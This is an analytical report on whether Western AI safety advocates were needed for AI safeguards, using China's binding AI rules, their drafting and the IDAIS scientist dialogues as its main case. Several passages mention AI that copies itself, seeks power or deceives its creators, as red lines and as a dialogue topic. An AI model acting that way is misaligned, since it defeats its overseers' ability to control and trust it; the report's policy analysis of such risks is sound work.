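# AI safeguards in China and other countries, and what they show about which actors were needed

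## How comparing countries can test whether an actor was needed

Since 2021 China has adopted binding national rules on artificial intelligence. The earliest covers recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what an app shows each user. Later ones cover AI-generated and AI-edited media (which Chinese regulators call "deep synthesis"), chatbots and other generative AI, labels on AI-made content and, since July 2026, AI companions. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), a study for the US think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found that China was the first country to introduce detailed, binding rules on some of the most common uses of AI. The European Union, several US states, South Korea, Japan and Vietnam have also passed AI laws.

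All of these contain safeguards, broadly defined as rules, standards, tests or company practices that aim to reduce harm from AI, whatever the motive. In North America and Europe, some of the pressure for safeguards comes from Western safety advocates: researchers, nonprofits and funders who campaign on severe risks from advanced AI, such as AI-aided weapons or loss of human control. These advocates had little documented part in making most of the Chinese rules, so China seems to already provide a test of how much they matter.

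China, for example, has required visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated content since September 2025. The EU and California have also passed laws that require labelling. If China required labels without Western safety advocates, we can ask whether advocates were needed for the laws in Europe and California.

The tempting answer is no. China's labels don't establish that, though they do establish something.

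### What "needed" can mean

The claim that advocates were needed for AI labels can be made in stronger or weaker forms. The strongest version is that no country gets labels without them. A more modest version is that California would have no labelling law without them, whatever happens in China or the EU. The weakest is that the law would have passed anyway, but advocates changed its timing or content. For example, they might have brought it forward by two years, or got hidden metadata added to a bill that had required only a visible mark.

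People often confuse these claims, usually without noticing. They then cite evidence that an actor wasn't needed everywhere as evidence that the advocates in California wasted their time.

Whether an actor was needed in one country or only changed the timing also depends on the period considered. If advocates brought a law forward from 2030 to 2026, they were needed for a law by 2026 but not by 2030. A claim that an actor was needed should therefore always state the place and period.

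Each version is a claim about something that did not happen. *Beyond Mill* (Seawright, 2018) sets out the account of causation now dominant in statistics, in which a cause's effect in a single case is the difference between what happened and what would have happened there if one thing had been otherwise. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so looking at other countries is an attempt to find a substitute for it.

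### Mill's two methods, and what survives of them

The standard tools for this come from the philosopher John Stuart Mill. His method of difference compares two cases that match in every respect but one. Suppose two countries were alike except that only one had safety advocates, and only that country had labels. The advocates would then be the cause of the labels, or an indispensable part of the cause.

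The method of agreement means finding cases that share the effect and only one earlier circumstance. If a dozen countries all have advocates and labels but nothing else in common, that suggests the advocates led to the labels. Mill explained in *A System of Logic* why this method is weaker than the method of difference. The same effect may have had different causes in different countries, and the shared circumstance may have played no part in any of them.

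Mill didn't think his methods would work on nations. He argued that two nations alike in everything else would also have the same trade policy, because laws are themselves effects of a country's position, interests and opinions. A difference in legislation therefore reflects other differences, without limit. Social scientists adopted the methods despite Mill's explicit rejection of this use, and *The strange career of Millian methods in comparative social science* (Kurzman, 2025) traces their rise from the 1970s.

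One part of the apparatus does survive, and it is the part that matters for "needed everywhere". A claim that X is necessary for Y forbids something: a case of Y without X. Only a case of that kind can refute it. Levy (2008), in *Case Studies*, points out that a single such case can be enough, provided the investigator has measured both things accurately. Levy also defends a practice that researchers normally treat as a fault, which is choosing cases because the outcome occurred in them. For a claim about necessity those are the right cases to choose. Countries without labels can't tell anyone whether labels require advocates. (They could say a good deal about whether advocates are *enough* to produce labels, which is a separate question and calls for places where advocates campaigned and lost.)

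So if China has labels, and Western safety advocates really played no part, then advocates are not needed everywhere. One country settles it.

Finding a safeguard in a country where an actor was absent shows almost nothing about whether that actor contributed to safeguards in California. Mill made the general point in 1843. When an effect occurs without a suspected cause, an investigator can conclude that "the effect is sometimes produced without it", but not that the cause contributes nothing where it is present.

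Seawright's notation shows where the bad inference goes wrong. The effect of advocates in California is

(California with advocates) − (California without advocates).

The second term is unobservable, so the comparison swaps in China:

(California with advocates) − (China without advocates).

California had advocates and China did not, but both have labels, so the advocates appear to have had no effect. That inference is valid only if California without advocates would have done exactly what China did without them. This is a very large assumption, because California is a US state with an elected legislature and China is a one-party state with an internet regulator whose main job is controlling online content. Seawright tries the same exercise on two conservative American billionaires, who share a country, a class and much of their politics, and concludes that even they differ in too many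 relevant ways for the comparison to identify a cause. China and California differ even more, so comparing them can't show whether the advocates were needed.

### Many routes to the same rule

The same effect can have different causes on different occasions. Death, for example, has many possible causes. Mill called this plurality of causes, and political scientists now call it equifinality. Mahoney and Goertz list it among the core concepts of qualitative research.

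Equifinality means that several paths can lead to the same outcome, so an actor can be unnecessary in general but necessary in a particular case. Levy describes theories in which a factor is necessary along only one of these paths. For example, a house fire doesn't require a short circuit, since lightning or arson can also start one. But if a house with dry timber and no arsonist burned down because of a short circuit, the short circuit was necessary for that fire.

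The same could be true of labels. In China, they might come from a regulator that fears rumours and fake videos and has the power to write its own rules. In California, a bill needs a sponsor, majorities in two houses and the governor's signature, and companies lobby at every step. A campaign group could be unnecessary in China but essential in California, or unnecessary in both. Comparing the two cases can't show which is true; that requires examining how the Californian bill passed.

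A second mistake is to misjudge whether two places have the same safeguard, which must be settled before asking whether they reached it by different routes. Measures that do the same job are functional equivalents, even if they have different names or were adopted for different reasons. A company's voluntary test before releasing a model might be equivalent to a test that a regulator requires, if both stop the same bad models from being released. Names and outward resemblance are poor guides to equivalence. Sheehan compares China's algorithm registry, in which companies must file information about influential algorithms, with a directory of algorithms in New York City. Both give the public a short description of what an algorithm is for and how it works. But the New York directory covers algorithms that city agencies use, so it helps citizens hold their government to account. The Chinese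 registry covers private companies and gives the state far more information than it gives the public, so it mainly helps the state hold companies to account.

The test fails if the standard for matching safeguards is too loose or too strict. Treating all filing requirements as equivalent would make China seem to have produced every safeguard without advocates, while counting only word-for-word copies would rule out using any Chinese safeguard as evidence about the West.

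### How far should one country move a belief?

"Refute" is too strong a word for a messy record, and Levy uses "falsify" only to mean sharply lowering confidence in a claim. Probability theory gives a way to calculate how much confidence should fall. The following example and its numbers are invented.

Suppose someone is 60% confident that countries adopt AI labels only if Western safety advocates press for them. How surprised should this person be if China adopts labels and no document shows such advocates pressing for them?

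If labels don't need advocates, it isn't very surprising. China has reasons of its own to want labels, so give it a probability of 0.8. If labels do need advocates everywhere, this should be impossible on a strict reading. But records have gaps, and an advocate may have had a hand in it through some channel that nobody wrote down, so give it 0.2 instead of zero. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, then yields

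(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 27%.

The belief has fallen from 60% to about 27%. That is a big drop from one country, and still some way from refutation.

Now suppose that Chinese drafters had read Western proposals for labels, and that advocates had helped to shape those proposals. China could then adopt labels with no advocate anywhere near Beijing, even if labels do depend on advocates somewhere upstream. The evidence is much less surprising for the person who believes in the advocates. Raise the 0.2 to 0.5:

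(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.30 / 0.62 ≈ 48%.

The weight of the Chinese case depends on the ratio between how likely China's rules would be if advocates were needed and how likely they would be if advocates were not needed. If these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, the case counts four to one against advocates having been needed. If the drafters could have borrowed ideas from abroad, the first probability rises to 0.5 and the case counts only eight to five. China's rules therefore can't count for much until someone finds out what their drafters had read.

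The same calculation shows why China's example barely affects a narrower claim, that California would have no labelling law without advocates. Whether that claim is true makes little difference to what Beijing does, so the probability of Beijing acting as it did might be 0.75 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. Belief in the claim, again starting at 60%, would then fall to 58%.

### Who writes China's rules

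To find out what the drafters had been reading, we need to know who they are. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), an internet regulator created in 2014, wrote most of these rules. Its central mission has always been online content, though it has also taken on cybersecurity and data policy. Sheehan calls it "one organization with two nameplates" because it is part of the Communist Party's bureaucracy and also has an identity as a government body.

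A rule starts in one of the CAC's more than a dozen bureaus, each with its own network of outside experts. The CAC has less in-house expertise in AI than in content control, so it relies heavily on these experts. It may consult over a hundred of them on a single rule, and sometimes it has one of them write the draft. The draft goes to the other bureaus, then to other ministries, then out for public comment. After revision, it goes back to the ministries before the CAC publishes the final text.

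By the time a rule is final, it often has more signatures. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, co-signed both the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms and the 2022 rules on deep synthesis. The State Administration for Market Regulation, the antitrust authority, co-signed only the 2021 rules. The CAC's own draft of those rules did not ban using algorithms for monopolistic practices, but the final version did, and Sheehan thinks the antitrust authority most likely asked for the ban. This is decent evidence that the authority changed the content of the rules, but it is not evidence that the rules needed the authority in order to exist.

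These documents differ in legal rank, which English headlines about "China's AI law" tend to obscure. Laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, come from the National People's Congress, the national legislature, or its standing committee. Administrative regulations rank below laws and come from the State Council, which is roughly the cabinet. Departmental rules come from ministries and bodies such as the CAC, and usually have "measures" or "provisions" in the title. They bind companies but must stay within the laws above them. China's rules on algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI, labels and companions are all departmental rules, so none of them needed a vote in the legislature.

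A standard is a technical document that spells out how to do what a rule demands, and much of what companies have to do appears in standards rather than in the measures themselves. The important ones for AI come from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. Some Chinese standards are mandatory and many are only recommended, but companies may have to meet the recommended ones in practice. A measure may tell a company to make its chatbot safe without saying how safe, and an official who has to decide will use whatever test exists. In October 2023, for instance, a draft standard set out specific tests for a generative AI model to pass before its provider could register it.

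The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) also complicates comparisons between countries, because it means both safety and security. The "algorithm security self-assessment" that companies file with the CAC could equally be translated as a "safety self-assessment", and translators face the same choice with a 2018 speech in which Xi Jinping called for AI to be *anquan*, reliable and controllable. Sometimes the Chinese authors seem to intend both senses, as with an industry committee on AI *anquan* from September 2023 whose name Sheehan translates as "Safety and Security Governance". A Western reader who sees "AI safety" in a translation may think of loss of human control when the official who wrote it meant leaked data or forbidden political content. The opposite mistake is just as easy, because a translator who always writes "security" can cause readers to miss a real test for dangerous behaviour. Readers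 can tell which meaning applies only by checking what the document requires.

### Following a rule back to its sources

Comparing countries gives weak evidence about any one of them, so most of the evidence has to come from process tracing, which means using documents and interviews to reconstruct which steps and people led to a decision. Sheehan has done the most useful process tracing of China's early AI rules.

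*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. The first is real-world roots, such as a new technology or business model that creates a problem and limits the possible responses. The second is Xi's views and party ideology, which determine whether officials see a problem and what kind of problem they see. The third is the "world of ideas", where academics, think tanks, journalists and company lobbyists argue over what to do. In the fourth, the party and state bureaucracies turn some of these ideas into the text of a regulation. The layers are porous, and a proposal may move back and forth between them several times.

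Sheehan found little sign that Xi was deciding everything in AI policy as of 2023, although outsiders often assume that he does and that the second layer alone determines policy. State media often credit Xi with directing policy in other fields, but they had not done so for the AI rules. The rules also lacked the uncompromising style that tends to follow Xi's personal attention. Most of the activity was in the world of ideas and the bureaucracies. If that is right, the absence of any of many people might have changed a rule, so naming "the Party" is not enough to identify the necessary actors in China.

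Sheehan works backwards through the funnel. He starts with the finished rule, breaks it into its terms, concepts and requirements, and traces where each one first appeared and who carried it forward. For example, officials had been talking about deepfakes before the rule used the phrase "deep synthesis". The research arm of Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, proposed that phrase as a more neutral term in a May 2020 report. Chinese state media had never used it before then, and in January 2022 it was in the title of the CAC's draft.

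That is strong evidence of where the words came from, but weaker evidence of influence, because Sheehan could not establish how the phrase got into the drafting. Tencent's lobbyists may have pushed it, or officials may have picked it up from general use. The phrase's origin is also no evidence that China needed Tencent in order to regulate deepfakes, which in December 2020 the party's Central Committee had already put on its list of problems that new laws should address. Sheehan had better evidence about the origin of a clause on workers' rights in the 2021 rules, because advisers who had taken part in the drafting explained what had prompted it. Such testimony is rare because most drafting happens in private.

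The method also starts from existing rules, so it finds people whose contributions appear in the text but tends to miss anyone who blocked or delayed a proposal, or who persuaded an official of something general that no clause records. Foreign influence is especially easy to miss. An idea from abroad can influence a rule through a translated report or a Chinese professor's footnotes without any foreigner dealing with the CAC, and the signatures on the finished rule will not show it.

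## How Western ideas, products and safety advocates reached Chinese rule-makers

China's experience can show whether AI safeguards depend on Western safety advocates only if those advocates were absent when Chinese officials wrote the rules. The people who shape Chinese AI policy have always had contact with the West. They read American research and watched ChatGPT spread, and since 2023 some of China's best-known computer scientists have signed joint statements on catastrophic risk with Western colleagues.

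Western ideas, products and safety advocates reached China in different ways. Ideas travel through the press and scholarship, sometimes without their authors' knowledge, and a product can create a new problem for a regulator wherever its maker is based. Advocates, however, have to go in person or send someone. Western ideas reached China early and ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but sustained contact with the advocates began only in 2023, after Chinese regulators had signed their first two sets of AI rules.

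### Ideas in the press and in scholarship

American research on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings made with AI, reached Chinese readers before China had a deepfake scandal of its own. In August 2018, *Science and Technology Daily* ran the first article on deepfakes in Chinese state media, about a project to detect fake videos by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The scandal came in February 2019, when a clip went viral in which an internet user had swapped one actress's face for another's in an old television drama. *Beijing Youth Daily* covered it and cited a video explainer from the Carnegie Endowment. Other articles drew on technical work at New York University and a fake Obama video from BuzzFeed. Sheehan found that nearly all the early state-media articles on deepfakes cited US research.

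Western ideas also reached Chinese rule-makers through scholars. The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms protect delivery workers because of a magazine exposé. Its writers relied on Chinese sociologists of labour, who often cited American academics such as Nick Seaver, known for the concept of "algorithms as culture". An expert the CAC consulted on the rules also mentioned New York City's directory of algorithms.

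The foreign sources behind these early debates include a defence agency, a news site, a sociologist's reading list and a mayor's office. Hardly any of them came from people campaigning on catastrophic risk, so not every American citation is evidence that Western safety advocates had influence.

Citations are also limited evidence of Western influence, because they show only that a journalist or professor had read something, and the drafters may have acted for other reasons. In April 2019, two months after the face-swap clip, a subcommittee of China's legislature announced a ban on using technology to fake a person's likeness, saying that "some ministries" had raised the issue. American research may have helped those ministries understand deepfakes, but they were alarmed by a Chinese scandal.

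### Borrowing from European law

Chinese lawyers have long worked from foreign texts. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of how EU rules spread abroad, notes that Chinese legal documents often refer to EU regulation. The clearest example in a field close to AI is China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which resembles the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). According to *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists* (2023), the GDPR was only one of China's templates, and the drafters borrowed from it selectively, without adopting all of its philosophy. The paper calls this "strategic acceleration" because borrowing helped China write a law quickly and give it legitimacy.

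On that account Europe changed the timing and wording of the privacy law. Whether China would have had no such law without Europe is another matter. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, had produced a draft by 2005, eleven years before the EU adopted the GDPR. (Europe had had a data protection directive since 1995, however, so even the 2005 draft may not have been independent.)

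For AI, the closest resemblances to EU law are in scholars' drafts that the state has not adopted. In August 2023 a team at the same academy, led by Zhou Hui, published a model AI law. It proposed a new national AI office that would keep a "negative list" of risky products and services. Companies would need a permit to develop or offer anything on the list, but would only have to file information about everything else. Jason Zhou, writing in the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, saw "some resemblance" to the EU AI Act in this grading by risk. Another commentator, the lawyer Hunter Dorwart, noticed that both texts divide duties among similar groups, such as developers, providers and users.

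The penalties are a smaller clue to Western influence. In DigiChina's translation of the *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), the maximum fine for serious violations is 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue. China's privacy law has the same 50 million yuan figure but a 5% ceiling, while the GDPR's ceiling is 4%. The drafters may have taken one number from each law, or the match could be a coincidence.

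*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a rival draft that followed in March 2024, proposed extra duties for "critical AI". That category includes foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, if they reach certain levels of computing power, size and use. The EU AI Act also uses computing power to pick out the general-purpose models with the strictest duties. Zhang Linghan, one of the drafters, told Huanqiu, the website of the state-run *Global Times*, that the proposal demonstrated China's own wisdom in AI governance, so she had little reason to list the clauses that came from the EU.

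Neither draft is legally binding. The legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. In April 2025, senior legislator Zhou Guangquan saw no immediate urgency for a comprehensive law and was reluctant to draw on the EU's risk-based approach, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025). Zhou Hui's team has continued its work anyway, and *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues) still proposes licences graded by risk.

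European influence on Chinese AI law is therefore easiest to find where it has had the least effect. The CAC's binding rules may also borrow from Europe, but the EU AI Act was an unlikely model for the earliest of them, the rules on recommendation algorithms. When Chinese regulators signed those rules in December 2021, the Act was still a proposal, published eight months earlier. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* also concludes that China has largely followed its own path.

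### ChatGPT and the need for new rules

OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after Chinese regulators signed the deep synthesis rules in November 2022. The rules technically covered ChatGPT, since they apply to technologies for generating or editing text, but their drafters had not expected anything so capable or popular. Regulators quickly decided they needed new rules and finished the generative AI measures within eight months.

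OpenAI's product was enough to prompt Chinese regulation without anyone at the company arguing for it, because a chatbot that writes convincingly on any subject is an obvious problem for a government that controls what people read. OpenAI probably affected the timing of the rules, since Chinese labs were already training large language models and one of them would presumably have released a popular chatbot eventually. OpenAI may well have been necessary for China to have a chatbot rule by August 2023, but it is much less likely to have been necessary for one by 2026.

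The products behind the two earlier sets of rules were Chinese. The news app Toutiao drew officials' attention to recommendation algorithms. The face-swapping app Zao did much the same for deepfakes in 2019, when it became the most-downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days of its release.

### When the advocates arrived

In May 2019, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research lab, published the Beijing AI Principles with leading universities and companies. These prominent principles encourage research on the risks of superintelligence and of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. They also call for cooperation to avoid a malicious race. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, played a leading role in developing them.

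The Principles were voluntary. They share themes with the Asilomar AI Principles, published two years earlier by the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risk. The overlap is a reason to suspect borrowing, but it doesn't show that an American advocate helped draft the later document.

Concordia AI is the nearest thing to a standing link between the Chinese and Western communities. It is a Beijing-based social enterprise founded by Brian Tse, a former investment banker, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a profile for a conference in Singapore. Tse is also an affiliate of GovAI, a Western research nonprofit on AI governance. GovAI's profile *Brian Tse*, which still lists his company as Concordia Consulting, credits him with the Chinese version of OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles.

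Neither profile of Concordia AI gives a founding date or names a funder. The funding matters because an organisation with staff in Beijing and money from Western philanthropists would partly count as a Western advocate. Without that information, it is safest to describe Concordia AI as a Chinese organisation with close Western ties. It was active by August 2023, when it organised the English translation of Zhou Hui's model law. Jason Zhou, who compared the draft with the EU AI Act, worked for Concordia AI.

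Much of Concordia AI's documented work carries information out of China. Its staff publish English briefings and an annual report on AI safety in the country, and have collected papers with Chinese authors on the safety of the most advanced models. In the papers from April 2023 to May 2024, Concordia AI found growing attention to power-seeking and to chemical or biological misuse. AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*, an Oxford University profile of a Concordia AI manager, lists work with the United Nations, the global AI safety summits and "Track II" dialogues, which are unofficial talks between people from different countries.

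Concordia AI has also become more visible inside China. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, it launched a new version of its platform for monitoring the risks of leading models, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Speakers at its forum there included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who advises the Chinese government on AI. The forum gives Concordia AI an audience among policy advisers, but there is no record linking it to the drafting of a binding rule.

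The best-documented in-person meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley convened the first with two Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023. Yao won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Zhang is a former president of the search company Baidu. The nonprofit Safe AI Forum supports the series. The first statement called for coordinated global action on AI safety, and its signatories included Zeng Yi and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

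The second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list of red lines. The signatories wrote that nobody should develop AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. They included Xue Lan, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance. The next day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who IDAIS says were enthusiastic. The scientists did have access to officials, but IDAIS organised the dialogue and is describing its own success, and it doesn't name anyone they met.

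Influence could also run from China to the West. In July 2024, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-affiliated research lab, and a group of Chinese policy advisers published a report titled "AI Safety as Global Public Goods". At the third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, the scientists called AI safety a "global public good". The fourth dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, was about AI systems that deceive their makers, and the scientists again met senior officials.

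| Date | Binding Chinese rules | Contact on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | | Beijing AI Principles (voluntary) |
| Aug–Dec 2021 | Recommendation algorithms: draft and signing | |
| Jan–Nov 2022 | Deep synthesis: draft and signing | |
| Apr–Jul 2023 | Generative AI measures: draft and final text | BAAI holds a safety forum with Western scientists (June) |
| Oct 2023 | | First dialogue, near Oxford |
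| Mar 2024 | | Second dialogue, Beijing; meeting with officials |
| Sept 2024 | | Third dialogue, Venice |
| Jul 2025 | | Fourth dialogue, Shanghai; meeting with officials |
| Sept 2025 | Labelling measures take effect | |
| Jul 2026 | Companion measures take effect | Concordia AI's forum, Shanghai |

The first two sets of rules clearly came before sustained contact. The generative AI measures nearly did, as the CAC had published its draft two months before the BAAI forum. For the labelling and companion measures, dates can't rule out a role for advocates, so the subject matter is better evidence. The dialogues dealt with weapons, deception and loss of control, while these measures cover marks on synthetic media and emotional dependence on chatbots.

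### How opinion shifted among Chinese scientists

The advocates had more to do with a change in what senior Chinese scientists said about catastrophic risk. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, dates the first signs to around 2020. The following year Gao Wen, the director of a major state-backed lab, co-wrote a paper on AGI. It described a system that keeps improving itself until it far surpasses human abilities, and warned that the result would be catastrophic without countermeasures. These arguments were familiar abroad, but Gao had unusual standing in China. As of August 2024, Gao was the only scientist who had led the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, in a study session on AI.

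In September 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control. ChatGPT made the subject more urgent, and Yao, who had touched on safety in talks since about 2020, spoke about it more often and more forcefully in 2023. That October Yao and Xue Lan joined Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, in writing a paper that warned of human extinction and asked large AI companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting at which party leaders set economic and social policy, called for oversight systems for AI safety. The call appears in a passage on public safety, near food, drugs and biosecurity, and Sheehan is confident that it does not refer to AI-generated content.

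Sheehan attributes this mainly to Chinese scientists rather than foreigners. Momentum began among them, and in China academics sit on government advisory bodies and have more say in policy than company executives do. In his account, foreign scientists were co-authors and fellow signatories, and Chinese researchers built on their technical work. He doesn't credit the foreign scientists with the plenum's decision. He also doesn't treat China's attendance at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 as proof of sincere concern about AI safety, since Chinese officials also feared being excluded from international rule-making.

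Xi Jinping's drafters cannot have taken the call for human control of AI from the dialogues. His Global AI Governance Initiative included it on October 18, 2023, and the first dialogue met on October 31. The science ministry's committee had already called for human control in September 2021.

The concern was still not entirely home-grown. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes a 2015 article in which Huang Tiejun, the BAAI's chairman, wrote about a machine "superbrain" that could match or surpass the human brain. The article came long before the dialogues, but it ended with a quotation from Alan Turing translated into Classical Chinese. The 2021 paper that Huang co-wrote with Gao classifies the dangers of AGI much as Western researchers already had. In 2023 Huang signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training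 the largest models. Yao spent thirty years at American universities before returning to China in 2004.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of the AI field in China, seems to have got there by another road. His complaint was that neural networks are brittle, opaque and hard to control. In a 2022 speech Zhang remarked that people had expected to lose control only once machines approached human intelligence, but had lost it while the machines were still rudimentary. (Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, which gives him a motive to stress the problem.)

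Most of the scientists' statements that Logogram draws on are in Chinese, many from speeches to Chinese audiences, so they are unlikely to have been meant to impress foreigners. Logogram acknowledges that some of these scientists may still simply want to look far-sighted.

Western arguments appeared in documents from institutions close to the state. In June 2024 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, cited Hinton's fears of an AI takeover to explain why AI needs an evaluation regime. The next month, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly called for China to found an AI safety institute like those in Britain and the United States. Elmgren and Guest report both events in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*

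It is hard to see who could have taken the argument to China's leaders if Gao, Yao and Xue had not. The records of Huang and Zhang Bo suggest that the concern would have arisen even without Hinton, Bengio and the Western advocates, though probably later and in different words.

### Whether borrowing spoils the comparison

If Chinese drafters used Western ideas, China may be a poor example of a country without Western advocates. The same problem arose in the 1880s, when the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies and the statistician Francis Galton asked how many of them had copied their customs from one another. A copied custom isn't an independent observation, so if China copied a safeguard that advocates had won in California, the two places would together provide only one piece of evidence.

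The usual reply is that a country can borrow an idea without its author lobbying there. Nobody from the New York mayor's office had to visit the CAC for a Chinese expert to mention the city's directory. This is a good reply to the claim that a country needs local or visiting campaigners before it will adopt safeguards. That claim matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for a campaign in a particular capital, and China's first two sets of AI rules are strong evidence against it.

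Whether advocates are needed at an earlier stage remains an open question. Answering it requires finding out, for each safeguard, who produced the ideas its drafters borrowed.

The answer matters a good deal. In the earlier invented example, China's rules cut confidence that a safeguard needs Western advocates from 60% to about 27%. A fall of that size seems fair for the 2021 and 2022 rules, whose known foreign sources were mostly not safety advocates. China's measures against catastrophic risk are another matter, because scientists who advise the government had signed statements alongside the advocates. Anyone who thinks advocates are needed would half expect such measures to follow. If the probability of seeing them in that case rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the same calculation gives

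(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.42 / 0.74 ≈ 57%.

Confidence has hardly changed. China's early rules on algorithms and synthetic media are a reasonably good example of safeguards made without the actors this report examines, but anything it has done since 2023 about weapons or loss of control is a bad example.

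## The algorithm registry and the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms

China's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms were its first binding rules on AI, though they don't mention artificial intelligence. They grew out of a conflict over who edits the news, and they cover news and video feeds, search rankings and the systems that dispatch couriers.

### Toutiao and its missing editor

ByteDance, which later created TikTok, launched the news app Toutiao ("Headlines") in 2012. An algorithm picks stories to suit each user's interests, and by 2016 Toutiao was China's most popular news app. That December ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao was a neutral platform. He said it would not push values on its readers and did not need an editor-in-chief.

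The claim was badly timed, because Xi had recently demanded that official media serve the party. Before the month was out, *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, printed a rebuttal. Without naming Toutiao, the paper insisted that an era dominated by algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In September 2017 the paper's website ran three attacks on recommendation algorithms in three days, and the last ended with a call for better regulation.

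Regulators punished ByteDance before they wrote the 2021 rules. In December 2017 the Beijing branch of the CAC summoned the managers of Toutiao, and two days later the company replaced the app's default feed of social news with a channel of stories that suited the party. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The broadcasting regulator, which had also summoned the company, permanently banned another ByteDance app for sharing jokes. Zhang Yiming apologised in public.

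The party had legitimate complaints. Toutiao carried deceptive medical advertisements, and borderline pornography was common on similar apps. An employee of one such app told Sheehan that the team put more sexual content into people's feeds whenever monthly users fell. But Sheehan thinks control of the news mattered most. The party had coped with private newspapers and then with websites because a person always decided which stories to feature, and officials could hold that person responsible. At Toutiao, an algorithm chose the stories, so officials had no such person to hold responsible.

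### From punishment to regulation

The CAC did not yet know much about the technology. In early 2019 it asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body of companies, universities and state institutions, to set up a "Cyberspace Technical Committee". The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's think tank, led the committee together with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

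In its first year, according to a 2020 slide deck, the committee held workshops with academics and the big platforms and drafted a pledge in which companies promised to protect data, respect users' right to choose and spread "a positive and healthy online culture". It also wrote technical requirements for recommendation algorithms in news and finance, and by 2020 the alliance was offering news apps a certificate based on those requirements. The later rules cover many of the same topics, but Sheehan does not trace any particular clause to the committee and treats it mainly as a place where the CAC could learn and experiment.

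Meanwhile the CAC made a first attempt at a rule in its December 2019 regulation on online content. It told platforms to promote approved material and to respect users' "right to make selections", but didn't explain what that right meant. Covid then slowed progress for half a year.

The Central Committee's December 2020 list of problems for new laws named recommendation algorithms as well as deepfakes. Sheehan sees their inclusion as a success for the CAC, although it looks like an order from the top. In his account, the CAC had spent three years establishing itself as the regulator for recommendation algorithms and had now got them onto the leadership's agenda. If he is right, the list shows that the leadership approved of a rule, and perhaps that its approval was needed, but not that the leadership thought of the rule.

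The CAC published a draft on August 27, 2021 and took comments for a month. It approved the final text at an office meeting on November 16, the three co-signing authorities agreed, and the rules took effect on March 1, 2022.

The party's original complaint is still easy to find in the rules. According to *Translation*, Toner, Creemers and Webster's (2022) English version of the final text, companies must spread "positive energy" and set up ways for staff to intervene manually, so that front pages and trending lists show approved content. The rules also contain a good deal unrelated to editorial control. Users can switch recommendations off and delete the tags that an app has attached to them. Companies may not design algorithms that lead people into addiction, or charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits.

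Fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum, worth about $16,000 at the time, is negligible for ByteDance. The power to suspend updates to a service is a much greater threat, and ByteDance had already been through a three-week removal from the app stores.

### How couriers got into a rule about news

Article 20 requires companies that dispatch workers by algorithm to protect the workers' lawful rights, including pay and rest. This requirement has no obvious connection to the CAC's work on online content. It stems from a September 2020 exposé on food couriers in the magazine *Renwu*, which the drafting advisers cited.

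Two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled 98% of China's food delivery market. Their algorithms set each courier's route, deadline and pay, and competition shortened the deadlines until couriers ran red lights to meet them. *Renwu* described a courier who died under a bus and another who rode past the body because his own order was late. Sociologists who had surveyed couriers for years, including Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Zheng Guanghai of Central China Normal University, helped the magazine explain how the system produced such choices.

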